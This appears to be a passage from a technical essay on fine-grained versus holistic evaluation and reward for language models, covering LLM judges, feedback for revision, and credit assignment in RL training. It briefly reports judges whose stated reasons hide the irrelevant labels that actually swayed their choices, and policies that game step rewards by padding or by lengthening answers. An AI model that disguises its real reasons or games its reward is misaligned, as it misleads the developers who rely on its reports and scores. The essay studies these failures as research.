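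That may be true, but the two models were predicting different labels. The preference labels were direct human choices, with ties dropped. For completeness, a program compared the answers instead of a person. Workers had written corrected versions of some answers, and the program matched each corrected version, and four new answers from the model, to sentences in the passages. It then ranked the new answers by how well their sentences matched those of the correction. Labels computed by a fixed rule follow a pattern that a model can learn, even if the rule leaves out something important. The gap of almost 14 points therefore combines the effects of a narrower question and cleaner labels. It is not evidence about scoring smaller segments, because both models score the whole answer.

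Of the two models that judged smaller parts, one was right about irrelevance, repetition and incoherence 69.6% of the time, and the other was right about facts 77.8% of the time. About 68% of the sentences in the training data had no factual error, so a model that always predicted "no error" would be right about 68% of the time if the test data were similar.

### What LLM judges gain from detail

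*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared detailed judgements of news summaries with judgements of the whole summary, using GPT-4 as the judge for both. The detailed method first asks GPT-4 to check each sentence for factual errors, then gives it a list of key facts from the article and asks which ones the summary contains, and where. A summary gets 33% for faithfulness if one of its three sentences is correct, and 75% for completeness if it contains three of four key facts. The rival method, G-Eval, gives each quality a single rating for the whole summary.

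| Agreement with human judgement | FineSurE | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, single summaries | 0.833 | 0.841 |
| Completeness, single summaries | 0.688 | 0.314 |
| Completeness, with key facts written by GPT-4 | 0.571 | 0.314 |
| Completeness, ranking of 25 systems | 0.949 | 0.908 |

The first three rows are Pearson correlations and the last is a rank correlation. Checking sentence by sentence gave no advantage on faithfulness. The advantage on completeness was large, even when GPT-4 also had to write the list of key facts.

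Part of FineSurE's advantage comes from the design of the test. G-Eval has no rating for completeness, so Song and colleagues used its coherence rating instead, and the human scores, like FineSurE's, were shares of key facts found. When they rewrote G-Eval's prompts to ask about completeness and include the key facts, FineSurE stayed well ahead. The remaining advantage makes sense, since it is hard to notice what a text lacks without a list of what it should contain. But the advantage mostly disappears when the scores are averaged to rank systems, much as it did for the professional translators. With key facts from GPT-4, FineSurE's ranking correlation was 0.905, about the same as G-Eval's.

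FineSurE also gave steadier results than G-Eval. When Song and colleagues ran each method three times, agreement between runs on conciseness was 0.91 for FineSurE and 0.76 for G-Eval, though the difference on faithfulness was small. FineSurE was worse at identifying the type of error than at detecting one. GPT-4 judged whether a sentence contained a factual error with 86.4% accuracy, counting sentences with and without errors equally. It named the right type of error only 42.2% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing among the seven types. The later GPT-4o reached 52.6%.

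Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, gave language models the harder job of marking the exact words at fault. The texts included weather forecasts, product descriptions and football reports that other models had written from data. The researchers used an F1 score to measure how far two annotators' marks overlapped and had the same category. Pairs of crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test scored only 0.13 with each other. All six language models agreed with the human marks better than that. On translations, where the human annotators were professionals, the best model scored 0.22 with the humans, who scored 0.25 with each other.

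Despite the F1 score of 0.13, Kasner and colleagues judged 49.5% of a sample of the language models' marks completely correct, and 45.3% of a sample of the crowd workers'. The models' sample also included a task on spotting propaganda. Only 24% of the models' correct marks overlapped with a human mark of the same category. Annotators often miss many real errors that others find. The number of errors found in a text therefore depends heavily on the annotator, which makes a single annotator's count a poor way to choose between two similar outputs. Several annotators would help, and language models make that affordable. Marking 1,000 outputs cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

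### Errors on a checklist

A list of key facts is a simple rubric, so FineSurE also gives some idea of how reliably a language model judges single criteria. GPT-4's yes-or-no verdicts on whether a summary contained each fact agreed with human verdicts at an alpha of 0.65, about the same as the 0.66 among three human annotators. Whether a summary contains a fact is easier to judge than most criteria.

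When two outputs differ on only one criterion, a judge's errors on the others can hide the difference. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and the judge gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. On the criterion where the outputs differ, the judge ranks them correctly 81% of the time, ties them 18% of the time and reverses them 1% of the time. If a developer compares totals, errors on the other nine criteria also count, and the better output wins 60% of the time, ties 24% of the time and loses 16% of the time. The developer could compare the separate verdicts instead, but they would show, on average, between one and two differences that don't exist.

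A longer rubric therefore doesn't necessarily separate similar outputs better. Each added criterion may catch a real difference, but it also adds noise to every comparison where the outputs don't differ on it. A single score avoids this problem but has its own noise, so only measurement can show which method is better. Chen and colleagues, citing papers from 2025 and 2026, write that checklists consistently outperform scalar reward models. But a scalar reward model usually also differs from a checklist judge in its training and labels, so such a comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist.

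### When the whole is more than its parts

The most basic objection to all these methods is that a text's quality isn't the sum of separate qualities. Heineman and colleagues give the example of a sarcastic sentence about a film that runs for nearly three hours "with a post-credits scene, no less". The language model Alpaca turned the aside into a plain sentence about how that scene completes the story. The reordering made the text clearer but removed the sarcasm. An annotator can record this loss only after reading the whole passage, and it doesn't belong to any particular word.

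Some evidence supports this objection. Professional translators using a single scale ranked systems almost exactly as MQM did, and G-Eval matched FineSurE on faithfulness. The annotators for LENS also agreed more on overall quality than on separate qualities, though that comparison was imperfect. Kasner and colleagues themselves say that marking words doesn't suit omissions or overall style. Chen and colleagues mention one study in which fixed rubrics did not approximate complex reward functions well, and another in which rubrics with several dimensions reliably approximated human judgement.

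Freitag and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who scores a translation already notices errors and weighs them, but doesn't write them down. A written list of errors lets people with different needs compute different scores from it. The publisher of the medicine leaflet could count a major error as 50 points instead of 5, and translation A would then lose by 50 to 5. The publisher couldn't reweight the errors this way if each translation had only a rating of 70.

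The reply works best for faults that an evaluator can point to, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact. It works less well for the lost sarcasm, because an evaluator who added the criterion "keeps the author's tone" would still have to judge the tone from an overall impression of the text.

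## Whether the feedback is good enough to act on

If an evaluator can point to a fault, somebody may be able to fix it. This is why Dou's second claim, that fine-grained feedback is more precise and interpretable, matters in practice. The claim covers several properties, and feedback can have some without the others.

### Four properties of feedback

Feedback is specific if it identifies a particular part or aspect of the output, and correct if its claims about the output are true. It is faithful if it gives the real reason for the score. It is useful if it helps a person or a model write a better version.

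The solution to the fraction problem correctly reached 5x = 6x − 14 but then gave x = 7 instead of 14. "The answer is wrong" is correct feedback but not specific. "The line 5x = 6x − 14 is wrong, because 2 times 7 is 12" is specific but false. "The last line doesn't show its working" is specific and correct, but a student could follow it by adding working and keeping the 7. It would be more useful to point out that putting x = 7 back into the fraction gives 7/14, which is 1/2, not 2/5. Even false feedback can be useful. If a teacher blamed the second line and told the student to solve the equation again from there, the student would probably reach 14.

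Faithfulness depends on how the judge reached the verdict, so reading the comment isn't enough to assess it. Suppose an LLM judge has the stored answer, 14, and rejects the solution only because its answer, 7, is different. The judge then writes that the last step contains an arithmetic mistake. This comment is correct, specific and useful, but it doesn't give the actual reason for the rejection. If the stored answer were wrong, the same judge would reject a correct solution and might invent a mistake to explain why.

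*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) measures the gap between correct and useful feedback, using explanations that language models wrote for refused requests. If a request was refused for two reasons, an explanation that gives only one is correct, but someone who fixes only that problem will be refused again. Three LLM judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations for such refusals a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. These ratings hardly distinguished explanations that would have got the request through from those that wouldn't. In a random pair with one of each, the useful explanation was rated higher only about 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would change the outcome, one judge reached 97%. Asking a judge directly whether advice would work therefore helps, but a developer would need some exact checks to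 find out which judges can answer that question.

### Training a model to explain errors

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, trained a model to write a report that gives each error's location, type and severity and explains why it is an error. Since such reports by humans are scarce, they had GPT-4 create the training data by putting errors into good sentences. They gave GPT-4 a sentence and specified the errors to add, for example two major errors of particular types. GPT-4 then wrote a paraphrase of the sentence to serve as the reference, a version with the errors, and the location and explanation of each error.

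The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 such examples for each of four kinds of evaluation. The resulting model, InstructScore, takes an output and a reference and generates the report. The score is the sum of the penalties, which use MQM's weights for major and minor errors but are negative.

This method assumes that GPT-4 makes the errors it is told to make. In the paper's sample of the data, the requested errors included a grammar error. GPT-4 replaced "overwhelming the reader with too much information" with "making the reader bored with too many details", and explained that this changes the meaning. The new phrase is grammatical, so a model trained on this example learns a wrong label.

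Xu and colleagues found ten kinds of failure in InstructScore's reports. Six affect only one part of an entry, for example when the error type doesn't fit the explanation, the severity is wrong, or the location isn't in the output. The other four invalidate the whole entry, for example when the supposed error isn't an error or the report has already listed it. In one case, the reference contained the event name "Whole Family Loves Reading" and the translation had "family love reading". InstructScore's feedback was specific but wrong, since it marked "whole family loves reading" as an addition in the translation when those words appeared only in the reference.

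To reduce these failures, the researchers sampled several reports on each real translation and had GPT-4 check them by answering simple questions. A report's grade was the share of its fields that were correct, and an invalid entry counted as having all its fields wrong. A report listing four errors with four fields each would therefore get 11/16 if it had one invalid entry and one other wrong field. The researchers trained InstructScore further on the best report for each translation. Three people then checked reports on 100 translations from Chinese. The share of correct fields rose from 77.8% to 89.4%, and the share of errors that the reports covered rose from 82.4% to 85.6%.

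Kendall's tau between InstructScore's scores and human scores barely changed, from 0.404 before this training to 0.403 after it. A metric's explanations can therefore improve a lot without its scores improving, so good agreement with human scores is weak evidence that the explanations are correct.

*TIGERScore* (2023) describes a similar metric that needs no reference and takes its task from an instruction. It also gives a penalty for each mistake. With both metrics, a reader can add up the penalties to see where the score came from, which LENS doesn't allow. But this doesn't show how the model chose each penalty. InstructScore writes the severity of an error before the explanation, so the explanation may not be why the model called the error major.

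### Rubrics and reference answers

InstructScore's error types come from its training data. In *PROMETHEUS*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) built an evaluator to let users set their own criteria, such as whether a reply is formal enough to send to a manager. Prometheus, the predecessor of Prometheus 2, reads the instruction, the response, a rubric and a reference answer. The rubric describes one criterion and what a response needs to earn each score from 1 to 5, and the reference answer is a response that would earn a 5. Prometheus then writes feedback, followed by a score.

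The researchers wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 also wrote 20 instructions, and for each instruction it wrote five responses, one for each possible score, with feedback on each. The researchers then fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the resulting 100,000 examples.

They also trained smaller versions with 7 billion parameters, each without one of the components. On new rubrics, the full version's scores had a correlation of 0.847 with GPT-4's. The correlation fell to 0.745 without the rubric, 0.673 without training on written feedback, and 0.626 without the reference answer. The reference answer probably matters most because the evaluator no longer has to solve the task itself. If a judge has a worked solution to the fraction problem, it only needs to find where the two solutions differ. But somebody has to supply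 that solution, and the judge may mark a valid answer wrong because it uses a different method.

On 45 responses, each with its own rubric, the larger Prometheus model's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human annotators' scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4's. The annotators also preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in 58.6% of comparisons. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being too general and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical. The 45 cases included no mathematics or programming, where feedback is easier to prove wrong. On two other sets of instructions, Prometheus's correlation with GPT-4's scores was below 0.5, so its performance depended a good deal on how closely the task resembled its training data.

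InstructScore and Prometheus were both trained to judge text using GPT-4 output. Later evaluators have used human annotations, stronger general models or narrower questions. Researchers have also tested feedback by having a model act on it.

### Revising translations

A language model can use feedback on an output to write a new version, without any change to the model's weights. *LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether detailed feedback improves these revisions. Wenda Xu had also led the work on InstructScore.

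They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 to list the location, type and severity of each error without a reference text. This time the training data came from people, and included over 50,000 translations with MQM annotations and the long answers in which Wu and colleagues' workers had marked errors. Another copy of PaLM 2 wrote the original outputs and revised them. For comparison, the reviser received only a request to improve the text, a yes-or-no verdict on whether it had errors, or a score. The verdict and the score came from the same error-finding model, so comparing them with the full feedback isolates the effect of detail.

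| What the reviser received | English to German, all 2,037 | English to German, 465 with detected errors | Long answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 83.1 | 77.0 | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| Request to improve | 78.9 | 77.1 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
| Yes-or-no verdict | 83.3 | 77.9 | 21.6 | 29.1 |
| Score | 83.2 | 77.2 | 21.9 | 29.4 |
| List of errors | 83.5 | 78.6 | 26.1 | 30.5 |

The translation columns show MetricX, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference, and the other two show ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording. The list of errors gave the best result in every column. The gain is largest for long answers, but overlap in wording is a poor measure of their quality.

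The request to improve lowered the average for all German translations by 4.2 points but did no harm to the 465 with detected errors, so the loss must have come from rewriting the other 1,572, which fell by about 5.5 points on average. Much of the benefit of feedback here comes from the reviser leaving good translations alone, which requires only a yes-or-no verdict on each translation.

Professional translators compared the revisions of the 465 translations. They preferred the revision based on a list of errors to the one based on a verdict in 34% of cases, and preferred the verdict-based revision in 18%. When the alternative was a revision based on a score, they preferred the error-based revision in 33% of cases and the score-based one in 27%. Each translation had only one rater, so a gap this small could easily be chance. The human judgments therefore give weaker evidence than the automatic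 results that detailed feedback beats a score.

The error-finding model was also imprecise. Only 28% of the characters it marked in German translations were part of an error that human annotators had marked, and it found only 21% of all the characters the annotators had marked. But when the researchers used its feedback to revise translations by other systems, the results were only 0.2 to 0.3 MetricX points below those from human annotations. Feedback can be useful even when it overlaps little with human annotations.

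One revision may fix an error and introduce another, so Xu and colleagues also let the process run for up to ten rounds. They tried accepting every revision, which can make the text worse, and accepting only those that improve the score, which can get stuck. Their preferred method, simulated annealing, always accepts a better revision and accepts a worse one with probability e^(d/nT). Here d is the negative change in score, n is a constant, and T is a "temperature" that falls by 10% each round.

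With the settings used (n = 4 and a starting T of 0.8), a revision with one extra minor error has a 73% chance of acceptance in the first round and 45% in the tenth. For an extra major error, the chance falls from 21% to 2%. The process can therefore accept some worse revisions early on and becomes stricter later. After five rounds, translators preferred its results in 31% of cases and those of the stricter method in 22%.

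### Feedback on sensitive questions and essays

Many faults in an argument have no clear location, unlike a mistranslated word. *FINEST* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies answers to sensitive questions in Korean, such as whether terminally ill people should have a right to euthanasia. Language models often answer these with vague generalities. *FINEST* defines ten types of error in three categories: content (possible harm), logic, and appropriateness (whether the response answers the question).

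GPT-4o gave two kinds of feedback on 3,000 responses. Error-based feedback lists the faulty sentences, with a type and an explanation for each. Score-based feedback gives each category a score from 1 to 7 and a written justification. GPT-4o then revised the responses with one kind of feedback, only the definitions of the error types, or no guidance. The table shows how much each method reduced the share of sentences with errors.

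| Guidance for the revision | Content | Logic | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Definitions only | 34.7% | 6.6% | 13.7% |
| Error-based feedback | 38.2% | 12.4% | 24.2% |
| Score-based feedback | 29.1% | 15.7% | 33.1% |

Score-based feedback worked better for logic and appropriateness, although it locates faults less precisely. A missing step or a failure to answer the question is a fault of the whole response, so an overall comment may describe it better than a list of sentences. For content, most of the improvement came from the definitions alone, which did better than score-based feedback. Locating faults more precisely therefore helps with some faults but not others.

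These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgments of its own revisions. Human annotators preferred revisions made with score-based feedback to the original responses in 88% of 150 comparisons. But they didn't compare these revisions with ones made without feedback, so this result doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. The researchers also checked 53 samples of the feedback and found about 80% acceptable. They warn that revising an already good response can make it worse.

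An example from Oh and colleagues shows how a list of error types limits what feedback can cover. A response about attitudes to homosexuality in Korea seems to count the legalisation of same-sex marriage as progress already made, though South Korea had not legalised it. The feedback printed beside it criticises the response's vagueness and word choice but not this claim. The ten error types don't include factual errors, because Oh and colleagues considered honesty too hard to measure automatically.

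*FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) held the form of feedback constant and varied its quality. GPT-5.1 wrote eight comments on each of several aspects of student essays, such as content and organisation. Three small models trained for the purpose then rated every comment. The first rated specificity, based on how much of the comment refers to the essay and how much of the essay it covers. The second rated helpfulness, meaning whether the comment suggests changes that a student could make. The third, trained on the training data from Prometheus, rated validity, meaning whether the comment fits the rubric's description of the score the essay received.

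These ratings matched those of education experts more closely than ratings from GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Given two comments, the small model picked the more helpful one 86% of the time, compared with at most 62% for the general models. Training a model specifically to evaluate was therefore still useful even with general models from 2025 available, at least on this narrow task.

The experiment also confirms that the properties are separate. GPT-5.1's comments were most often the best on specificity and validity when it had both the rubric and the score that people had given the essay, but most often the best on helpfulness when it had only the rubric.

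Chu and colleagues tested whether better comments lead to better essays by having a model with 1.5 billion parameters revise 300 essays, as a stand-in for a student. Experts preferred the revision based on the highest-rated comments to the one based on the lowest-rated comments in 70.3% of cases. They saw a larger gap between the comments themselves, which they had rated 4.67 and 1.30 out of 5 for usefulness. Feedback that looks useful to a teacher may help less when the reviser can't follow it well. The benefit over an ordinary comment is also probably smaller, because the experiment compared the best and worst of eight comments.

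None of the three ratings directly measures whether a criticism is true of the essay. The validity model takes only the comment and the rubric as input. A comment could quote the essay, suggest a change and fit the rubric's description of a middling essay, and still criticise a sentence that has nothing wrong with it.

### Explanations written after the verdict

An explanation can also read well without being the reason for the score. In the clearest recent test, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They attached false labels, for example that one text was from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels. A model that relied only on the content of the texts would make the same choice both times.

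On 100 pairs of explanations written for general readers, GPT-4o chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. On 100 pairs of creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points. The dates never appeared in either model's reasons. They appeared in 46% of the reasons that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, gave for its choices between explanations, but those choices still shifted by 37 points. On the creative texts, its reasons never mentioned the dates, and its choices shifted by 31 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports similar results, in which the judges' reasons cited clarity, fluency or completeness.

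These experiments used obvious labels that a real evaluation could leave out, but other irrelevant features, such as length, are part of the text and harder to remove. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Marioriyad and colleagues also asked each judge to give its choice before its reason, so the reason can't have affected the choice, though it may still describe what led to it.

Prometheus writes its feedback before its score, so the feedback can influence the score. But Chu and colleagues found that the models they trained to score essays were consistently less accurate when the models wrote feedback first. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate score and feedback that could have influenced the score.

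*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, citing passages as evidence. It can't change these notes afterwards, and it has to score the texts from the notes alone before ranking them. In tests on 1,000 summaries, this made both rankings and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels. A judge that is only asked to reason through a list of criteria has more room to fit its reasons to a conclusion, so a detailed format doesn't guarantee faithful explanations. Resistance to labels doesn't guarantee them either, because a judge could ignore every label and still give reasons that played no part in its choice.

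Somebody who only wants to repair a text can often use an explanation even if it doesn't reflect what produced the judge's score. If the last line of the fraction solution is wrong, that line is worth fixing regardless of why the judge rejected the solution. Faithfulness matters more when a developer trains a policy on the judge's scores, because only the scores shape the policy. If the scores favour long answers while the explanations mention only clarity, the policy will learn to write longer answers, and the explanations won't show the developer why.

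## What credit assignment is and what a finer judgement can add

When a developer trains a policy on a judge's scores, the algorithm has to turn each score into changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. A finer judgement can help by taking account of something the holistic score missed, or only by moving the same reward closer to the tokens responsible for it.

### The update for each token

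Training aims to raise J, the average reward of the policy's outputs. PPO and GRPO both start from the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises J fastest:

∇J = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

- sₜ is the state at position t, meaning the prompt and all the tokens so far, and aₜ is the token that the policy chose next.
- π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to that token, and ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest.
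- Aₜ is the token's advantage.
- Σₜ adds up the terms for all the tokens in an output, and E averages over the outputs that the policy writes.

The reward enters this formula only through Aₜ, so credit assignment means choosing a good Aₜ. In REINFORCE, the simplest method, every token's Aₜ is the reward of the whole output (Zhang, 2026, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models). A negative Aₜ lowers a token's probability without indicating which token should replace it. If training penalises the 7 at the end of the fraction solution, the lost probability goes to other tokens that were already likely there, which may not include 14.

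The table compares three choices of Aₜ for that solution. The chances of success are invented. Each is the share of the policy's continuations from that point that would reach 14, and the chance before the first line is 0.25.

| Line | Chance of success after it | Change in that chance | GRPO | Step label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the numerator x | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.35 | +0.10 | −0.25 | 0 |
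| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.60 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.70 | +0.10 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.90 | +0.20 | −0.25 | 0 |
| x = 7 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.25 | −1 |

The GRPO column uses the earlier group, in which one of four outputs is right, but omits the division by the standard deviation. The step labels penalise only the last line if the algorithm applies each label only to its own line, which GRPO's variant for process rewards does not do.

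GRPO's uniform advantage is correct on average, apart from the effects of normalisation. The line 5x = 6x − 14 also occurs in solutions that reach 14, where its advantage is positive. Averaged over everything the policy might write next, the line's advantage depends on the chance of success after it, as it should.

Whether the final answer is right is a noisy measure of how good a single step is. Suppose one way of writing a step leads to the right answer 75% of the time and another way 70%. The policy would have to write about 640 solutions with each version for that difference to be twice its standard error. An evaluator that could recognise the better step directly would let the policy learn from far fewer solutions.

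### What a value function already supplies

PPO's value model estimates the value function V(s), the expected reward from state s onwards. When the only reward comes at the end of a text, the advantage of a line is the change in V from before the line to after it. The third column of the table shows these changes. The last line gets −0.90, and the correct lines get credit even though the solution failed. The changes add up to −0.25, which is the final reward of 0 minus the initial chance of success of 0.25.

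With a perfect value function, checking the final answer is therefore enough to locate the mistake. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses this principle to label steps without human annotation. The researchers train a verifier on outcomes alone, and its score for a partial solution estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly. They then compute the relative change in the score from each step to the next and use a threshold to decide where the first error is.

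Real value functions are less accurate. Zhang calls them notoriously hard to train for language models, because the value model has to process thousands of tokens and return one reliable number. Wu and colleagues had too little GPU memory for a value model as large as the policy, so they used smaller ones, pairing GPT-2 large with a value model built from GPT-2 base, and T5-large with one built from T5-base. Some of the benefit of their finer rewards may have come from compensating for a weak value model. They leave the effect of the value model's size to future work.

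VinePPO, a method that Zhang describes, estimates the value by sampling instead. The policy writes several continuations from a point in the text, and their average reward is the estimate. With eight continuations and a true chance of success of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.16. That is small enough to detect a fall from 0.9 to 0 but not a rise from 0.6 to 0.7. The computation required grows with the number of points and continuations.

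Even a perfect value function measures the policy's expected reward, not whether a line is correct. Suppose a solution contains the sign error 5x = 6x + 14, then loses another minus sign and arrives at x = 14. The final answer is right, so the reward is 1. If the policy usually makes these two mistakes together, the value hardly falls at the first one, although a teacher would mark both lines wrong. A correct line can also lower the value if it leads to algebra that the policy can't finish.

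### Information and placement

The teacher's marks on that lucky solution add information, because a check of the final answer can't reveal the two mistakes. A value function learns from the same final-answer rewards, so it adds no information about what makes a solution good. It only improves the choice of which tokens get credit for a reward.

Most comparisons of fine-grained and holistic rewards change both the judgement and the tokens that receive the reward. Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer's first sentence wrongly claims that water takes longer to boil there, and its second explains that water boils at a lower temperature. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The second gets +0.3 and +0.5, and the complete answer gets +0.3 for completeness. These rewards total +0.9,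 while the holistic preference reward for the same answer is −0.35. A preference score has no natural zero, so the signs can't be compared directly, but the holistic reward is clearly not the same judgement assigned to fewer tokens.

The two versions of Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment differ in what annotators were asked, how many reward models the researchers trained, how accurate those models were, and where in the text the rewards were assigned. If the policy trained on the finer rewards does better, any of these differences could be the reason. Wu and colleagues write only that more specific and localised signals are a potential explanation.

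To test whether the placement of rewards matters, a comparison must hold the information in them fixed. For the question-answering task, a developer could compute the same finer rewards, add them up, and give the total to the last token. If training on the total worked as well as training on the separate rewards, the benefit would have come from the better judgements. To test the effect of the judgements instead, the developer could keep every reward at the end of the output and change only the judge.

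### One toxicity score divided among sentences

Wu and colleagues' other experiment, on detoxification, gives the cleanest comparison of placement. It trains GPT-2 large to write less toxic continuations of web prompts that tend to provoke offensive text. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, scores the text from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most toxic.

Let pⱼ be the score of the first j sentences of an output with n sentences. The holistic reward is 1 − pₙ, and it goes to the last token. In the fine-grained version, sentence j earns the score before it minus the score after it, pⱼ₋₁ − pⱼ, so a sentence that makes the text more toxic gets a negative reward. When these rewards are added, every score except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

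(p₀ − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂) + … + (pₙ₋₁ − pₙ) = p₀ − pₙ

This telescoping sum differs from the holistic reward by 1 − p₀. Since p₀ is the score of an empty text, this difference is the same for every output and doesn't change which outputs are best.

Suppose p₀ is 0 and the score is 0.05 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.50 after the third. The sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.10, which add up to −0.50. The holistic reward is 0.50, which is 1 more. Both versions use the same judge and rank outputs the same way, and they differ only in where the reward is placed. The sentence-level version requires the judge to score more texts, because each sentence's reward is calculated from the scores of partial outputs. Wu and colleagues mention these extra queries as the drawback of the method.

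The equality holds only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If the algorithm discounts rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each token, an early increase in toxicity lowers the total reward more than a late one of the same size, and the sum no longer telescopes.

Better placement doesn't guarantee that the toxic sentence gets the blame. If an algorithm had no value model and gave each token the sum of all the rewards still to come, the three sentences would get −0.50, −0.45 and +0.10, so the harmless first sentence would get the most blame. The only improvement over the holistic reward would be that the third sentence would no longer be blamed for what came before it.

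PPO narrows the credit further. For each token, it computes the reward plus the value estimate after the token, minus the estimate before it. A token's advantage is the sum of this quantity over that token and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ at each step. If γ is 1 and the value model gives the same estimate everywhere, a token 40 places before the end receives 13% of a holistic reward when λ is 0.95. It receives 67% when λ is 0.99. If the reward instead comes at the end of a sentence, ten tokens later, the token receives 60% of it even when λ is 0.95. Finer placement therefore lets a developer use a smaller λ, which limits the noise from distant rewards.

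Wu and colleagues tuned the two versions separately and ended with λ = 0.99 for the holistic reward and 0.95 for the sentence rewards. They weighted the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model at 0.3 for the holistic reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. They had found that a heavier penalty leaves the text more fluent but more toxic, and chose settings that gave the two versions similar fluency. Giving each method its best settings is fair, but it means the final runs differed in more than where the rewards were placed. The lighter penalty may partly explain why the sentence rewards led to less toxic text.

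### Reward shaping

Researchers studied this kind of rearrangement long before language models. In reward shaping, a designer adds extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. The danger is that the learner pursues the extra rewards instead. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state, and the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

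F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the shaping rewards telescope like the toxicity scores. A learner that leaves a state and comes back gains no net shaping reward, and any policy that is optimal with the shaping is also optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward not based on a potential may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the task.

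The detoxification rewards fit this form almost exactly. Here the potential of a partial text is minus its toxicity score after the last complete sentence, and it becomes 0 once the output ends. Shaping the holistic reward with this potential gives each sentence a reward of pⱼ₋₁ − pⱼ, plus an extra 1 at the end of every output, which makes no difference because it is constant.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping rewards have the same effect as raising a learner's initial value estimates. It compares two learners that store Q-values, which estimate the future reward of each action in each state. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both make identical updates, and they choose actions with identical probabilities under almost all common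 action-selection rules.

The proof covers Q-learning and its relatives, not PPO, but a similar cancellation occurs in PPO when γ is 1. Suppose the value model is exact, and let m be the expected toxicity of the finished text, given the text so far. With the holistic reward, the value is 1 − m. With sentence rewards, the value is the toxicity score of the completed sentences minus m. In both cases, the quantity that PPO computes for each token equals the fall in m caused by that token. A perfect value model would make the two placements equivalent, so any benefit from moving the reward must come from errors in the value model or from differences in the settings.

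According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a potential close to the value function of the best policy works well, while a poor one can slow learning and waste exploration, though it doesn't change which policy is best. For toxicity, the score so far is probably a good guide to the final score. In the fraction problem, a potential based on the number of lines in the solution would be useless.

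Many step rewards are not based on a potential. If each correct line earns 1 point, a policy can raise its total by writing more correct lines that don't help, such as x = x. A potential-based reward would give that line no reward, because it doesn't change the chance of success. In their question-answering task, Wu and colleagues give each part of a sentence −1 if it contains an irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passage and +1 if it doesn't, times a weight. That total also depends on the number of parts, so these rewards change the training goal as well as where the reward is placed.

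PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, counters padding by valuing a partial solution according to the worst step still to come instead of the sum of the later steps, so extra safe steps can't make up for a bad one.

### Whether step labels are needed at all

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) asks whether learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder than learning from step rewards. It compares two versions of a fixed collection of outputs that each have H steps. One version gives the learner the reward for every step, and the other gives only the total reward for each output.

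Their method turns the second kind of data into the first:

1. Split the outputs into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the function that assigns a reward to each step so that the totals match the observed ones as closely as possible, by least squares.
3. Use this function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Run any algorithm that learns from step rewards on the result.

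Their main theorem limits the error that this introduces. With high probability, for every policy π,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / N )

J(π) is the policy's true average reward and Ĵ(π) its average under the fitted step rewards. N is the number of outputs, |R| the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ the chance that the bound fails. The sign ≲ means "at most a constant times". C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often π reaches them to how often the policy that produced the data did.

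Quadrupling the number of outputs halves the bound. If each output has ten times as many steps, the same guarantee requires 1,000 times as many outputs, provided C and the other terms stay the same. Jia and colleagues treat this polynomial growth as acceptable because the usual fear was exponential growth, and they leave removing these factors to future work. The bound is an upper limit, so the number of outputs actually needed may be much lower.

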